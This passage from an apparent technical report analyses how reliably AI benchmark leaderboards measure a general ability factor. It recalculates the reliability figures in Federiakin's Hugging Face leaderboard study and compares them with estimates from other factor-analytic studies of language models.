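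Analysts can also calculate the smallest detectable difference in the benchmark's own points. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, did this for four sets of questions on which AI judges marked answers from 0 to 5. The results ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand also collected 60 improvements claimed in published papers. Their median was 0.28 points, which is too small to detect with any of the four sets.

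Anand prefers the smallest detectable difference to reliability because it does not depend on the variance in ability among the systems tested, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen systems. Its uncertainty was about 7% either way, compared with over 100% for the ability variance. It also stays the same, in points, when other models are added to the comparison.

### What more benchmarks buy

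The effect of more testing is easiest to see in the ratio of real variance to error variance, which is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). Averaging twice as many comparable tests leaves the real variance unchanged and halves the error variance, so it doubles the ratio. Converting the ratio back into a reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If n is the new number of tests divided by the old number, then

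new reliability = nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six benchmarks with a combined reliability of 0.789 have a ratio of 0.789 ÷ 0.211, or 3.74. A reliability of 0.90 requires a ratio of 9, which is 2.41 times as large, so the leaderboard would need 15 comparable benchmarks (2.41 × 6 = 14.4, rounded up). A reliability of 0.95 requires a ratio of 19, which would take 31 benchmarks.

| Comparable benchmarks | Reliability | Standard error |
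|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.789 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.882 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.903 | 0.31 |
| 31 | 0.951 | 0.22 |
| 159 | 0.990 | 0.10 |

The first nine extra benchmarks reduce the standard error by 0.15, and the next sixteen reduce it by only 0.09. Starting from a reliability of 0.579 requires many more benchmarks, 40 to reach 0.90 and 83 to reach 0.95, because the ratio of reliable variance to error variance is only 1.38.

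According to *A Simple Model to Determine the Efficient Duration of Exams*, the formula can apply to whole subtests as well as single questions, but the added material must be comparable, meaning similar in kind to the original. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that reliability rises at the predicted rate even when the pool mixes several abilities, provided test forms are drawn from it at random. The score then measures average performance across the pool more precisely, but that average need not represent a single general ability. Leaderboard operators choose benchmarks deliberately, not at random, so the figure of 15 is a planning estimate. The number would fall if the benchmarks reflected the general factor more strongly than the present six, and rise if they reflected it more weakly.

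### Why more questions are not enough

Stanford AIMS Lab also applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the number of questions in a benchmark. A 50-question benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 reaches 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200. These figures describe how reliably the benchmark measures performance on its own type of question, not general ability.

On the older leaderboard, question sampling accounted for only about 0.4% of the error variance when MMLU was used to measure the general factor. If the same were true of all six benchmarks behind the reliability of 0.789, unlimited questions would raise that reliability only to 0.790. Even if question sampling caused a tenth of the error variance, the reliability would rise only to 0.81.

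*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied this limit in AI agents, which are language models connected to tools by software called a scaffold. The study analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. For ranking models across diverse tasks, a single benchmark had a projected reliability of about 0.44. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projection to 0.75.

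The Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.88 for nine times as much comparable testing. The actual reliability was lower for two reasons. The total number of tasks did not grow, so the error from sampling tasks stayed the same. Some models also work better with particular scaffolds, and adding benchmarks does not reduce the error this causes. Hardy and colleagues calculate that, within individual benchmarks, adding infinitely many tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, given the few scaffolds tested.

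Anand found a similar limit for AI judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, scores from a single current judge could not reach a reliability of 0.80, however many questions were used, because each judge favours some systems over others. Reaching 0.80 required five judges.

Federiakin proposes analysing benchmarks task by task as another way to lower the standard error. BIG-Bench Hard, one of the six benchmarks on the newer leaderboard, contains 23 tasks, so splitting it would give 23 scores instead of one. This could improve the weights and, as Federiakin points out, reveal which tasks have something in common beyond general ability. But splitting adds no new answers, and tasks from one benchmark often share a format or a skill. If the analyst treats their residuals as independent, the calculated standard error will fall more than the real one.

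### Near-duplicate benchmarks

New benchmarks can have the same problem. The Spearman–Brown formula works because independent residuals tend to cancel in an average, and residuals that two benchmarks share do not. If n otherwise comparable benchmarks have residuals that all correlate at r, they are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent benchmarks. In the older leaderboard data, Federiakin found a residual correlation of 0.40 between MMLU and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics questions. Two comparable benchmarks with that correlation are worth 1.4 independent ones.

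If the operators of the six-benchmark leaderboard added one closely related benchmark for each existing one, with a residual correlation of 0.5 within each pair, the twelve benchmarks would be only as reliable as eight independent ones. Reliability would rise from 0.789 to 0.83, not to the 0.88 predicted for twelve independent benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks to each group at the same residual correlation would never raise reliability above 0.88, because a group of any size is equivalent to at most two independent benchmarks.

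The usual reliability coefficients can hide this. *Do the Redundant and Locally Dependent Items of the LS/CMI Contribute*, which examines a questionnaire for predicting reoffending, explains that interdependent questions inflate alpha. *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* warns of the same inflation in health questionnaires. In the twelve-benchmark example, if the original six are equally good, alpha is 0.89, which implies a standard error of 0.33 when the real one is 0.41.

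## The Hugging Face leaderboard study and its reliability figures

Federiakin's leaderboard study, published in January 2025, bases its warning about high-stakes decisions on two reliability figures, 0.579 and 0.789, which it attributes to the factor scores. The published tables indicate that both figures instead describe a plain sum of benchmark scores. The factor scores are much more precise, although nearly all of their precision comes from two benchmarks.

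### The two leaderboards

On 30 November 2024, Federiakin downloaded the results from two versions of the leaderboard. Version 1 had scores for 3,792 models on six benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC (grade-school science), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (both commonsense reasoning), and TruthfulQA (questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions). Version 2 had 1,543 models and six harder benchmarks.

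| Version 2 benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as a required word or format | about 500 | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 23 varied tasks, from logic to detecting sarcasm | 6,511 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark | 1,324 | No |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 448 | Yes |
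| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 areas, with ten options per question | 12,032 | Yes |

These models are old, and all were openly available. Hugging Face closed version 2 of the leaderboard to new entries on 13 March 2025, when it listed 4,576 models. According to Kearns, its operators considered it obsolete because the six benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models. The study is still useful for examining the method, but its scores provide no information about today's strongest systems.

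### Logits and the correction for guessing

Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, whereas factor analysis assumes that scores have no limits. For version 2, Federiakin therefore converted each accuracy p into a logit:

logit = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In logits, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 29% becomes −0.9 and 1.7% becomes −4.0. The conversion stretches differences near the bottom of the scale. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the logit, compared with 0.05 for going from 30% to 31%. The version 1 tables are in ordinary percentage points.

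Federiakin analysed version 2 twice, first with raw accuracies and then with scores corrected for guessing. The correction, described in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, subtracts the accuracy expected from random guessing and rescales the remainder so that a perfect score stays at 100%. On GPQA, which has four options per question, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) ÷ 75, or 46.7%. Scores below the guessing level become 0. IFEval and MATH need no correction because a random answer is very unlikely to be right.

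A score of 0 has no logit, and Federiakin does not state how the analysis handled such scores. The choice could matter a lot, since replacing 0 with 0.1% gives a logit of −6.9, while 0.01% gives −9.2.

### How well one factor fitted

Federiakin started with a single-factor model with uncorrelated residuals, then improved it with a "greedy" search, repeatedly adding the residual correlation expected to improve fit the most and refitting the model.

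The table uses two measures of fit. For the comparative fit index (CFI), Federiakin treats values above 0.90 as acceptable and above 0.95 as good. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the mismatch between the data and the model, so lower is better. Values below 0.08 count as acceptable and below 0.05 as good.

| Data | Correlations added | CFI before and after | RMSEA before and after |
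|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2 | 0.901, 0.964 | 0.304, 0.209 |
| Version 2, raw | 5 | 0.965, 0.997 | 0.134, 0.057 |
| Version 2, corrected | 4 | 0.979, 0.996 | 0.092, 0.052 |

The model for version 1 never reached an acceptable RMSEA. Adding a third correlation gave ARC a negative residual variance, which is impossible, so Federiakin went back to the model with two. Federiakin warns that the version 1 factor scores come from a poorly fitting model.

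The version 2 models fit much better, but searching for correlations to add made a good fit easier to achieve. With six benchmarks, the one-factor model has nine degrees of freedom, meaning nine independent ways it could fail to fit the data. Each added correlation removes one. The final model for the raw scores has only four left, and Federiakin did not test it on a separate set of language models.

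Some of the added correlations are easier to explain than others. In the raw scores, MATH and MMLU-Pro have a residual correlation of 0.21, which Federiakin attributes to the mathematical and technical questions in MMLU-Pro. Federiakin finds the positive correlation between GPQA and MuSR "somewhat puzzling" and suggests that expert knowledge may require models to process a lot of context. Although the same models answered the same questions, only two of the pairs that the search selected for the raw scores, GPQA with MuSR and IFEval with MuSR, also appear in the corrected model, so explanations of individual pairs deserve little weight.

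The general factor is more stable. Every benchmark loads positively on it in all three analyses, and Federiakin concludes that the leaderboard ranks models on one characteristic that resembles general intelligence.

### What Federiakin concluded about precision

Federiakin calls the raw scores' reliability of 0.579 "relatively low" and the corrected scores' 0.789 "moderate", and attributes the improvement to the guessing correction suppressing random noise. Federiakin does not specify how reliable a score must be for high-stakes decisions, or which decisions the warning covers.

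The paper also compares factor scores with the leaderboard's own averages. In version 1, the best models were the same on both measures, but the order of those in the middle could change considerably. Federiakin observes from a chart of the version 1 factor scores and their standard errors that many models do not differ significantly. A ranking by average score can therefore suggest a difference between models that the evidence does not support.

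### Which score the reliabilities describe

The calculations from here on are not Federiakin's. They use the rounded values the paper prints for its final models, so the last digit of a result may be slightly off.

The paper's reliability formula is omega, the coefficient for a plain sum. Because some residuals are correlated, the total variance of the sum includes twice their covariances as well as the residual variances. For the raw version 2 scores, the loadings in logits are

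0.671 + 0.433 + 1.491 + 0.141 + 0.102 + 0.594 = 3.432

The square of this is 11.78. The residual variances add up to 7.70 and twice the covariances to 0.72, so omega is 11.78 ÷ (11.78 + 7.70 + 0.72), or 0.58. The same steps apply to the other two datasets.

| | Version 1 | Version 2, raw | Version 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sum of loadings | 6,175 | 11.78 | 42.29 |
| Sum of residual variances | 437 | 7.70 | 11.27 |
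| Twice the residual covariances | 40 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Omega, recalculated | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Reliability in the paper | not given | 0.579 | 0.789 |

The recalculated values nearly match the published ones. Federiakin calculated the reliabilities with semTools, an add-on for the statistical programming language R, and its documentation supports the same reading. *Composite Reliability using SEM*, the manual page for the version Federiakin used, gives this omega formula and describes the score as a scale sum or scale mean. For weighted scores, it refers readers to another function, documented in *Calculate maximal reliability*. By default, the first function divides by the observed variance of the sum rather than the variance implied by the fitted model, which may explain the small gap between 0.78 and 0.789.

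The published reliabilities and the standard errors they imply, 0.65 and 0.46, therefore apply to an unweighted sum of six logits. The leaderboard ranks models by an average of percentages, and Federiakin ranks them by weighted factor scores, so neither uses that sum.

For version 1, the formula does describe the leaderboard's average, because that analysis used percentage points. The average's reliability is 0.93, far higher than either published figure, but this estimate is less trustworthy because the version 1 model fits poorly.

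### One benchmark supplies most of the error

A plain sum nominally weights every benchmark equally, but a benchmark with widely spread scores influences the total more. In the raw data, MATH logits have a standard deviation of 3.0, compared with 0.44 for BBH and 0.17 for GPQA. MATH therefore accounts for 6.80 of the 7.70 units of residual variance, or 88%. Leaving it out would raise omega from 0.58 to 0.82.

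MATH has such a large spread because the models did so badly on it. The mean logit, −4.0, corresponds to an accuracy of 1.7%. One standard deviation below the mean corresponds to 0.09%, or about one correct answer out of 1,324. On the logit scale, the difference between 1 and 13 correct answers is 2.6, larger than the difference between accuracies of 30% and 80%.

Many of those low scores were also wrong. In February 2025, after Federiakin had collected the data, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reported faults in the leaderboard's marking of MATH answers. Models had to finish with a prescribed sentence, and the software often marked correct answers as wrong if they were introduced differently. It also failed to recognise some equivalent forms, such as 1/3 and 0.333333. Hugging Face re-marked all 3,751 models submitted by then, and the average MATH score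 rose by 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, whose answers were usually in a format that the old software couldn't read.

The effect on a single comparison can be large. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists raw leaderboard scores for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, two models of similar size.

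| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| BBH | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| GPQA | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| MuSR | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Sum of logits | −2.4 | 1.3 |

The two models are close on everything except MATH, yet the sum puts Qwen behind by 3.6 logits, about 0.8 standard deviations of the sum. With the weights from Federiakin's raw-score model, Qwen's factor score is about 0.35 standard deviations ahead. The marking fault hardly affects the factor score, which gives MATH almost no weight because MATH scores agree poorly with scores on the other benchmarks.

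A reliability of 0.58 thus fairly describes the summed score, but because one very noisy benchmark dominates that sum, the figure is a poor guide to what the other five benchmarks can measure.

### The guessing correction did not reduce the noise

An analyst can stop any one benchmark from dominating the total by standardizing all six before adding them up. For the raw scores, the standardized loadings add up to 4.469, and the square of that sum is 19.97. The standardized residual variances add up to 2.46, and twice the sum of the residual covariances is 0.08, so omega is 19.97 ÷ 22.51, or 0.89. For the corrected scores, omega is 17.99 ÷ 20.95, or 0.86.

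Once the benchmarks are standardized, the apparent benefit of the correction disappears and raw scores do slightly better. Standardizing changes only the units of each benchmark, so the published improvement from 0.579 to 0.789 must also come from units. The correction left MATH unchanged but spread out the logits of the multiple-choice benchmarks, raising the standard deviation of BBH from 0.44 to 1.01 and that of GPQA from 0.17 to 2.47. MATH then made up a smaller part of the sum and lowered its reliability less.

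On GPQA, the correction seems to have added noise, as residual variance rose from 29% of the total to 60%. Subtracting the guessing level and rescaling cannot cause this alone, because a linear change leaves correlations the same. The noise probably comes from taking logits afterwards. If two models score 27% and 29% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, they differ by nine questions, which is well within the range of luck. Their raw scores are 0.10 apart in logits, but their corrected scores, 2.7% and 5.3%, are 0.72 apart. Many models on the leaderboard scored close to the guessing level, so the analysis magnified small, largely accidental differences between them. Setting below-chance scores to 0 makes this worse, since the result then depends on whatever value replaces the zeros.

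Correcting for guessing still makes sense for a leaderboard that averages percentages, because it gives benchmarks with different numbers of answer options a common starting point. Hugging Face introduced the correction for this reason.

### The factor scores are more precise

The precision of a factor score depends on how much information the benchmarks provide about ability, which is the sum of loading² ÷ residual variance across the benchmarks. For the corrected scores, the six contributions to this sum are as follows.

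| Benchmark | Loading | Residual variance | Information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.970 | 0.059 | 15.9 | 57% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.954 | 0.090 | 10.1 | 36% |
| GPQA | 0.634 | 0.598 | 0.7 | 2% |
| IFEval | 0.595 | 0.646 | 0.5 | 2% |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.568 | 0.677 | 0.5 | 2% |
| MuSR | 0.521 | 0.729 | 0.4 | 1% |

The total information is 28.1, or 27.2 after allowing for the residual correlations. The factor scores therefore have a reliability of 27.2 ÷ 28.2, or 0.96, and a standard error of √(1 ÷ 28.2), or 0.19. For the raw scores, the information is 43.1, the reliability 0.98 and the standard error 0.15.

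The same answers from the same models thus support very different reliabilities, depending on how an analyst combines them.

| Way of combining the six benchmarks | Reliability, raw | Reliability, corrected | Standard error, raw | Standard error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of logits | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Sum of standardized logits | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Weighted factor score | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

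Weighting usually improves reliability only a little, but it matters much more here because the benchmarks are so unequal. BBH has a residual variance of 6%, while MuSR, IFEval and MATH each have 65% or more, and a plain sum doesn't give BBH more weight to reflect this.

Federiakin's finding that many models do not differ significantly still holds after the recalculation, but in a weaker form. At a standard error of 0.19, two models must be about 0.52 standard deviations apart to differ clearly, compared with about 1.3 at the published reliability of 0.789. If abilities follow a bell curve, about 29% of random pairs are too close to tell apart, down from 69%.

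For version 1, the data behind Federiakin's remark, the model-implied standard error is only about 0.08. Even so, about 12% of pairs would be too close to separate, so the average model would be indistinguishable from roughly 450 others. With 3,792 models on one scale, many near-ties are inevitable. The 0.08 figure is itself doubtful, because ARC supplies about 85% of the information in version 1 and its residual variance is poorly estimated. That variance is 1.35 squared percentage points with a standard error of 0.69, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

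### Dependence on BBH and MMLU-Pro

The high reliability of the version 2 factor scores has a similar weakness. BBH and MMLU-Pro supply 93% of the information in the corrected scores, so the other four benchmarks contribute little. Removing benchmarks while keeping the other estimates fixed shows this.

| Benchmarks in the corrected score | Reliability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.96 | 0.19 |
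| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| BBH alone | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| All except BBH | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Only GPQA, IFEval, MATH and MuSR | 0.67 | 0.57 |

BBH alone is nearly as reliable as all six benchmarks together. The four weaker benchmarks, which cover science, instructions, mathematics and long stories, together reach only 0.67. The factor score, however reliable, does not reflect performance across six different kinds of test.

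BBH's contribution also depends on its residual variance, which is very small and uncertain. The estimate is 0.060 on the logit scale with a standard error of 0.017, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.027 to 0.093. If we ignore the residual correlations, the standard error of a model's ability would be 0.14 at the lower end of that interval and 0.21 at the upper end.

The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 1,543 models were independent, and many were variants of the same base models. If they provided only as much information as a quarter of that number of independent models, the standard error of the residual variance would double to 0.034, and the interval would run from about zero to 0.13. Even at the upper end, the standard error of ability would be only 0.22. Uncertainty about the residual variance could therefore lower the recalculated precision, but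 not to a level close to the published figures.

A more serious possibility is that what the fitted model measures as general ability is a narrow skill shared by BBH and MMLU-Pro, such as answering multiple-choice questions in the leaderboard's format. The results give some evidence against this. An analyst can calculate BBH's loading without MMLU-Pro, using the correlations among BBH, IFEval and MATH, and the last two are not multiple-choice tests. In the fitted model, BBH correlates with IFEval at 0.577 and with MATH at 0.551, and IFEval correlates with MATH at 0.338. The squared loading is 0.577 × 0.551 ÷ 0.338, or 0.94, which makes the loading 0.97, as before.

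Correlations computed from a fitted model always reproduce that model's loadings, so the test depends on how closely the fitted correlations match the observed ones. Federiakin does not report the observed correlations, but gives a typical discrepancy of 0.016. If the observed correlation between IFEval and MATH were 0.016 higher than the fitted one, BBH's squared loading would be 0.90 and the standard error of ability would be 0.21. A narrow multiple-choice skill is therefore unlikely to explain most of BBH's loading.

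Federiakin's explanation is that BBH and MMLU-Pro each cover a wide range of tasks, so their averages already resemble a general measure. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which introduced version 2 of the leaderboard, offers some outside support. It notes that BBH scores correlated well, on average, with human preferences between models.

Breadth does not show what the common factor is, though. Kearns analysed 19 BBH tasks from the same leaderboard, using 4,395 language models, and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. A separate statistical model that let size influence several distinct capabilities fitted the data better and did not contain that factor. BBH supplies more than half of the information in Federiakin's corrected factor scores, so part of their reliability may come from model size.

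## Reliability estimates from other sets of models and benchmarks

Other studies also suggest that general scores are more reliable than Federiakin's published figures of 0.579 and 0.789 indicate. Their models, tests and coefficients differ, but most of their estimates lie between 0.82 and 0.97. The highest values tend to come from tests that closely resemble one another or from coefficients that count narrower skills as real variance.

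### Twelve tests and 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) report the highest published estimate of hierarchical omega in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They used Hugging Face leaderboard results from March 2024 and assembled twelve tests, three for each of four abilities that intelligence researchers distinguish in people: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialized knowledge, and reading and writing.

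The leaderboard listed 3,862 models, many of them slight variations of one another. Ilić and Gignac used a clustering algorithm to remove near-identical entries, which left 2,680. They then dropped 264 models that had since disappeared from the site and one duplicate name, leaving 2,415. Finally, they compared the names of models with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and treated two models as too similar if 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. This last step reduced the set to 591 models.

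All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. In people, the mean correlation between cognitive tests is typically 0.45 to 0.50.

Their first factor model had four narrower factors, one for each ability, and a general factor above them. It failed because the software estimated negative residual variances for two of the narrower factors, and a variance cannot be negative. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that the general factor explained more than 100% of the variance in those two abilities. Such results often mean that a model has separate factors for abilities that cannot be distinguished in the data.

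Ilić and Gignac then explored the data without fixing a structure in advance and settled on a simpler model. It has a general factor behind all twelve tests, one narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and three pairs of correlated residuals. It fitted well on most measures, with a comparative fit index of 0.984. The general factor explained 66% of the variance in test scores, compared with 40% to 50% in human test batteries. Hierarchical omega was 0.94, compared with the mid to high 0.80s in human batteries.

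### Why the correlations are higher than in people

Ilić and Gignac attribute the strong correlations between tests partly to the precision of the individual tests, since random error weakens correlations. The tests' median reliability was 0.97, compared with an average of 0.88 in the manual of a leading human intelligence test and perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in ordinary use. Language models do not get tired or distracted, so they can take tests with thousands of questions, which reduces random error.

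A standard correction divides the correlation between two equally reliable tests by their reliability, which gives the correlation they would have without random error. For human tests, this raises the correlation from 0.475 to 0.54 if the reliability is 0.88, or to 0.61 if it is 0.775. For the language models, it raises the correlation from 0.73 to 0.75. Test precision therefore explains some of the difference between the human and language model correlations, but not most of it.

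The choice of tests probably explains more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their battery is narrower than a full human one and has no spatial tests. In people, verbal tests alone correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. The battery is also less varied than one might expect from twelve tests, because nine are sets of MMLU questions and the other three are GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The three knowledge tests, all from MMLU, are nearly interchangeable, with scores that correlate at 0.98 or 0.99.

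Ilić and Gignac also removed questions from some tests when performance on them did not rise with performance on the rest of the test. Test developers often do this, but it makes a test look more consistent than the original question set.

### A lower value from the published correlations

The published correlations and loadings point to a hierarchical omega below 0.94, based on the following calculation, which is not in the paper. The variance of a sum of standardized scores is the number of tests plus twice the sum of their correlations, which for these twelve tests is 12 + 2 × 48.0, or 108. The general loadings average 0.81, so they add up to 9.72, and the general factor contributes 9.72², or 94.5, of that variance. Hierarchical omega is then 94.5 ÷ 108, or 0.87.

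The published 0.94 would require a total variance of about 100. The narrower factor may account for the difference. Six tests load on it, with an average loading of 0.50, so it adds (6 × 0.50)², or 9, to the total. Leaving that out would give 0.95, close to the published value.

With a coefficient of 0.87, the general factor is about as dominant in these scores as in a good battery of human cognitive tests. The standard error of a summed score is then 0.36 standard deviations of ability instead of 0.24.

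A weighted factor score would be more reliable, but it would depend heavily on one test, a 53-question composite of statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. This composite has a general loading of 0.96, so on its own it measures the general factor with a reliability of 0.96², or 0.92. Its internal consistency is 0.93, so the model attributes almost everything the composite measures consistently to general ability. This makes the general factor hard to distinguish from skill at university-level mathematics questions.

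### Six structures for the newer leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues analysed answers to individual questions instead of benchmark averages. They covered more than 4,000 models on the same six benchmarks as Federiakin's version 2 data. Fitting a factor model to all roughly 20,000 questions at once was impractical, so they drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted six competing structures, and repeated the process 400 times.

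The table gives medians. The prediction column shows the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with both answers held back from the fitting. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Structure | Fit (CFI) | Prediction | Reliability of general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.31 | 0.90 | no general score |
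| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.55 | no general score |
| General factor plus unrelated specific factors | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| General factor plus correlated specific factors | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, which psychometricians call a bifactor model. In this model, each question reflects general ability and one skill specific to its benchmark, and the specific skills are unrelated to general ability and to each other. The sixth structure fits the correlations better but predicts new answers little better than chance, which suggests that it fits noise in the sample.

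None of the six reaches the usual CFI threshold of 0.90. Hardy and colleagues give more weight to prediction because, they argue, conventional cut-offs for fit come from studies with a few hundred test-takers and are poorly suited to a sample of 4,000.

The reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.89 correspond to standard errors of 0.42 to 0.33. The one-factor structure has the highest reliability partly because its single factor also captures skills shared by questions from the same benchmark. When specific factors capture those skills instead, reliability falls to 0.85.

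These values are for scores from small sets of questions, so they probably understate the reliability of the full leaderboard. Doubling the number of questions could raise a reliability of 0.85 to 0.92, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The real gain would be smaller, because questions from one benchmark test the same specific skill.

In the preferred structure, scores on the specific factors are much less reliable than the general score. Their reliability is 0.68 for instruction following (IFEval) and 0.62 for mathematics (MATH), but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four benchmarks, with BBH the lowest. A small set of BBH questions measures little besides general ability, which is consistent with BBH's very high loading in Federiakin's data.

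### Dependence between questions

Even the better structures left the answers to some pairs of questions correlated among models of equal ability, which psychometricians call local dependence. Hardy and colleagues tested each pair for a leftover correlation and found patterns that recurred across the 400 samples. Every structure underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related.

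One possible cause is a trait unrelated to the subject matter, such as consistently answering in the format the marking software expects. A specific factor can account for the trait if it affects only one benchmark, but if it affects all six, it inflates the reliability of the general score, as training on test questions can.

A shuffling test suggests that such influences cross benchmark boundaries. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures, the fit index of the preferred structure fell by only 0.05, so most of its good fit did not depend on which benchmark each question came from. They also note that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor by absorbing leftover correlations. No one has established whether this also happens with language models, so the estimate of 0.85 could be somewhat too high for this reason,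 even though small question sets make it too low.

### Variance linked to contributors

Hardy and colleagues also used generalizability theory to divide the variance in leaderboard scores among its sources. Their "contributor" category covers both the Hugging Face account that submitted a model and records of whether the model and its base model are still available.

| Source | Share of variance |
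|---|---|
| Benchmark difficulty | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture and generation | 4.2% |
| Type of tuning and deployment | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these, and unexplained variance | 42.2% |

The contributor share, about 9%, is larger than the shares for architecture and deployment combined. It reflects real differences in performance rather than random error, because some contributors have better training data or methods. It would be misleading only if someone attributed an advantage from a contributor's training methods to the model's architecture.

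The same figures give the reliability of a plain average of the six benchmark scores. Hardy and colleagues provide the formula, and the result here comes from applying it to their variance shares. Differences between models that persist across benchmarks make up 27.2% of the variance. Differences that change from benchmark to benchmark, along with the unexplained part, make up 29.8%. Averaging over six benchmarks divides the second amount by six, which leaves 5.0%:

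reliability = 27.2 ÷ (27.2 + 5.0) = 0.85

This estimate may be slightly low, because the unexplained part includes some real differences between models with the same contributor, architecture and tuning. The estimate nearly matches the 0.86 calculated from Federiakin's loadings for a sum of standardized, guessing-corrected scores. Both figures are for equally weighted scores on the same six benchmarks, but they come from different statistical models and partly overlapping sets of language models. For a single benchmark, the formula gives only 0.48.

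### Reliabilities that describe slopes

*AI Cartography* also reports reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.97 for a slope, which is how much performance rises when the number of parameters increases tenfold. These are easy to mistake for the reliability of models' scores.

The figure of 0.53 concerns ordinary benchmark scores. The slope differs between benchmarks, contributors and architectures, and its standard deviation is 94% of its average value. The reliability compares the square of the average slope with the variance of the slopes:

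slope reliability = average slope² ÷ (average slope² + variance of slopes)

A value of 0.53 means that the average slope poorly predicts how much a particular kind of model gains on a particular benchmark.

The reliability of 0.97 is for the general factor. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly estimated how much general ability rises with model size, using different random sets of questions and allowing for contributor and type of tuning. On average, it rose by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in parameters. At a reliability of 0.97, the estimates varied around that average by only about 0.18.

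Neither figure gives the standard error of an individual model's score. Researchers estimate a slope from thousands of models, so errors in individual scores largely cancel, and the estimate could be very precise even if the scores had a reliability of 0.50. The slope could also vary widely between benchmarks even if the scores were nearly free of error.

Hardy and colleagues also compared the leaderboard's ranking with one based on their general-factor scores. The two correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed there. Measurement error could explain this, but so could the scoring method. The scores take into account each model's size, type of tuning and contributor, which pulls a model's estimate towards the level typical of similar models. A small model with unusually high results would therefore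 fall in the ranking even if those results were accurate.

### Why variance explained is not reliability

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even more dominant general factor. It used results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

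That 75% describes the average benchmark: three-quarters of the variance in its scores comes from the general factor. It is not the reliability of a score that combines all ten. Combining benchmarks lets their residuals cancel, so the reliability also depends on how many there are. If v is the share of variance explained and the n benchmarks have equal loadings and uncorrelated residuals, then

reliability of the sum = nv ÷ (nv + 1 − v)

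| Variance explained | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 30 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A factor that explains a quarter of the variance can support a more reliable score than one that explains three-quarters, if enough benchmarks measure it. For the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, the formula gives a reliability of 0.97 and a standard error of 0.18. The loadings are all above 0.76, so differences between them cannot change these estimates much, but correlated residuals could. If several of the benchmarks test coding, for example, 0.97 would overstate how reliably the score measures general ability, because it would partly reflect coding skill.

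The 75% is a share of the total variance in the benchmark scores, including error, but some studies report a share of the "communal" variance, which is the part that all the extracted factors explain together. If all the factors together explained 60% of the total variance, a factor with 75% of the communal variance would explain only 45% of the total.

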